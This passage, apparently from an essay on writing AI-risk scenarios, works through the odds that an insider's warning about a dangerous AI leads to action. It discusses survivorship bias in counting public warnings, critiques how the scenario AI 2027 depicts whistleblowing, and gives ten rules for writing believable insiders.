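| An insider knows | 0.8 | 80 | 8% |
| Is willing to speak | 0.5 | 40 | 13% |
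| Reaches an audience | 0.9 | 36 | 7% |
| Is believed | 0.6 | about 22 | 11% |
| Someone acts | 0.3 | about 6 | 22% |

Doubling any of the five chances would double the result, but only the chance that an insider is willing to speak and the chance that someone acts are low enough to double without exceeding 1. The final step has the lowest chance, so raising it can increase the result the most.

Employees' willingness to speak raises the overall chance only up to a point. Suppose five people know about the danger instead of one, and each independently has a 0.5 chance of being willing to speak. The chance that at least one is willing rises to 97 per cent, but the overall chance rises only to about 13 per cent. Adding more willing employees cannot raise it further unless they also become more convincing or more powerful. If they organise, and their threat to leave doubles the chance that someone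 acts, the overall chance reaches 25 per cent, but it could fall close to zero if most of their colleagues organise against them.

The steps also affect one another. An employee who waits for better evidence is more likely to convince people, but she may speak too late for anyone to act. A reward might lead more people to come forward but make each of them a little less credible.

Success rates look too high when they are based only on warnings that became public. In 60 of the 100 cases nobody is both informed and willing to speak, so the public never hears of the danger. A historian who counts only the 36 warnings that reached an audience will find that about 6 succeeded and put the success rate at 18 per cent, nearly three times the true figure. The set of 216 frauds has the same problem, because it excludes frauds that never came to light.

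A scenario that describes only a successful warning hides the calculation completely, because each step simply follows the last. *AI 2027* does better because the committee ignores the warning in one of its endings. But in both endings an insider knows of the problem, somebody speaks out, a newspaper prints the story and much of the public believes it. A reader comparing them may conclude that insiders have about an even chance of success. But with these numbers, both endings come from the 22 cases in which people believe the warning, and the scenario has no ending for the other 78.

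### Rules for writing insiders into a scenario

A scenario writer may still choose the 6 per cent outcome, since unlikely things happen and some are worth preparing for. These rules should help the writer make that choice more honestly and create a more believable insider.

1. Give the insider a job, a contract and something to lose. Decide when her shares vest, whether she has a visa, and what the law lets her tell to whom.
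2. Put at least one manager between her and the person who decides. Then work out what the manager would write in a one-line summary of her warning.
3. Ask who could check the document she leaks. If only twenty experts can judge it, describe how they disagree and which of them the newspapers quote.
4. Consider someone other than an employee. A hacked company, a rival or an outside evaluator might notice the danger first.
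5. Investigate the leak. Choose whom the company suspects, whom it suspends, and what their colleagues stop saying on the company's messaging system.
6. Let the people who have left keep talking. Some of them will have new employers, and one may be advising a senator.
7. Find out what most of the staff want, including those who are about to sell shares. If the company slows down, write the letter they would sign against it.
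8. Use an executive order or a contract for anything the government does within weeks. Allow years for a law.
9. Write down a probability for each of the five steps before writing the scene, and publish the product with the story.
10. Sketch at least one version in which the warning fails early. It can be a paragraph long: an engineer reads a strange test result in September, mentions it to her manager, and goes back to work.
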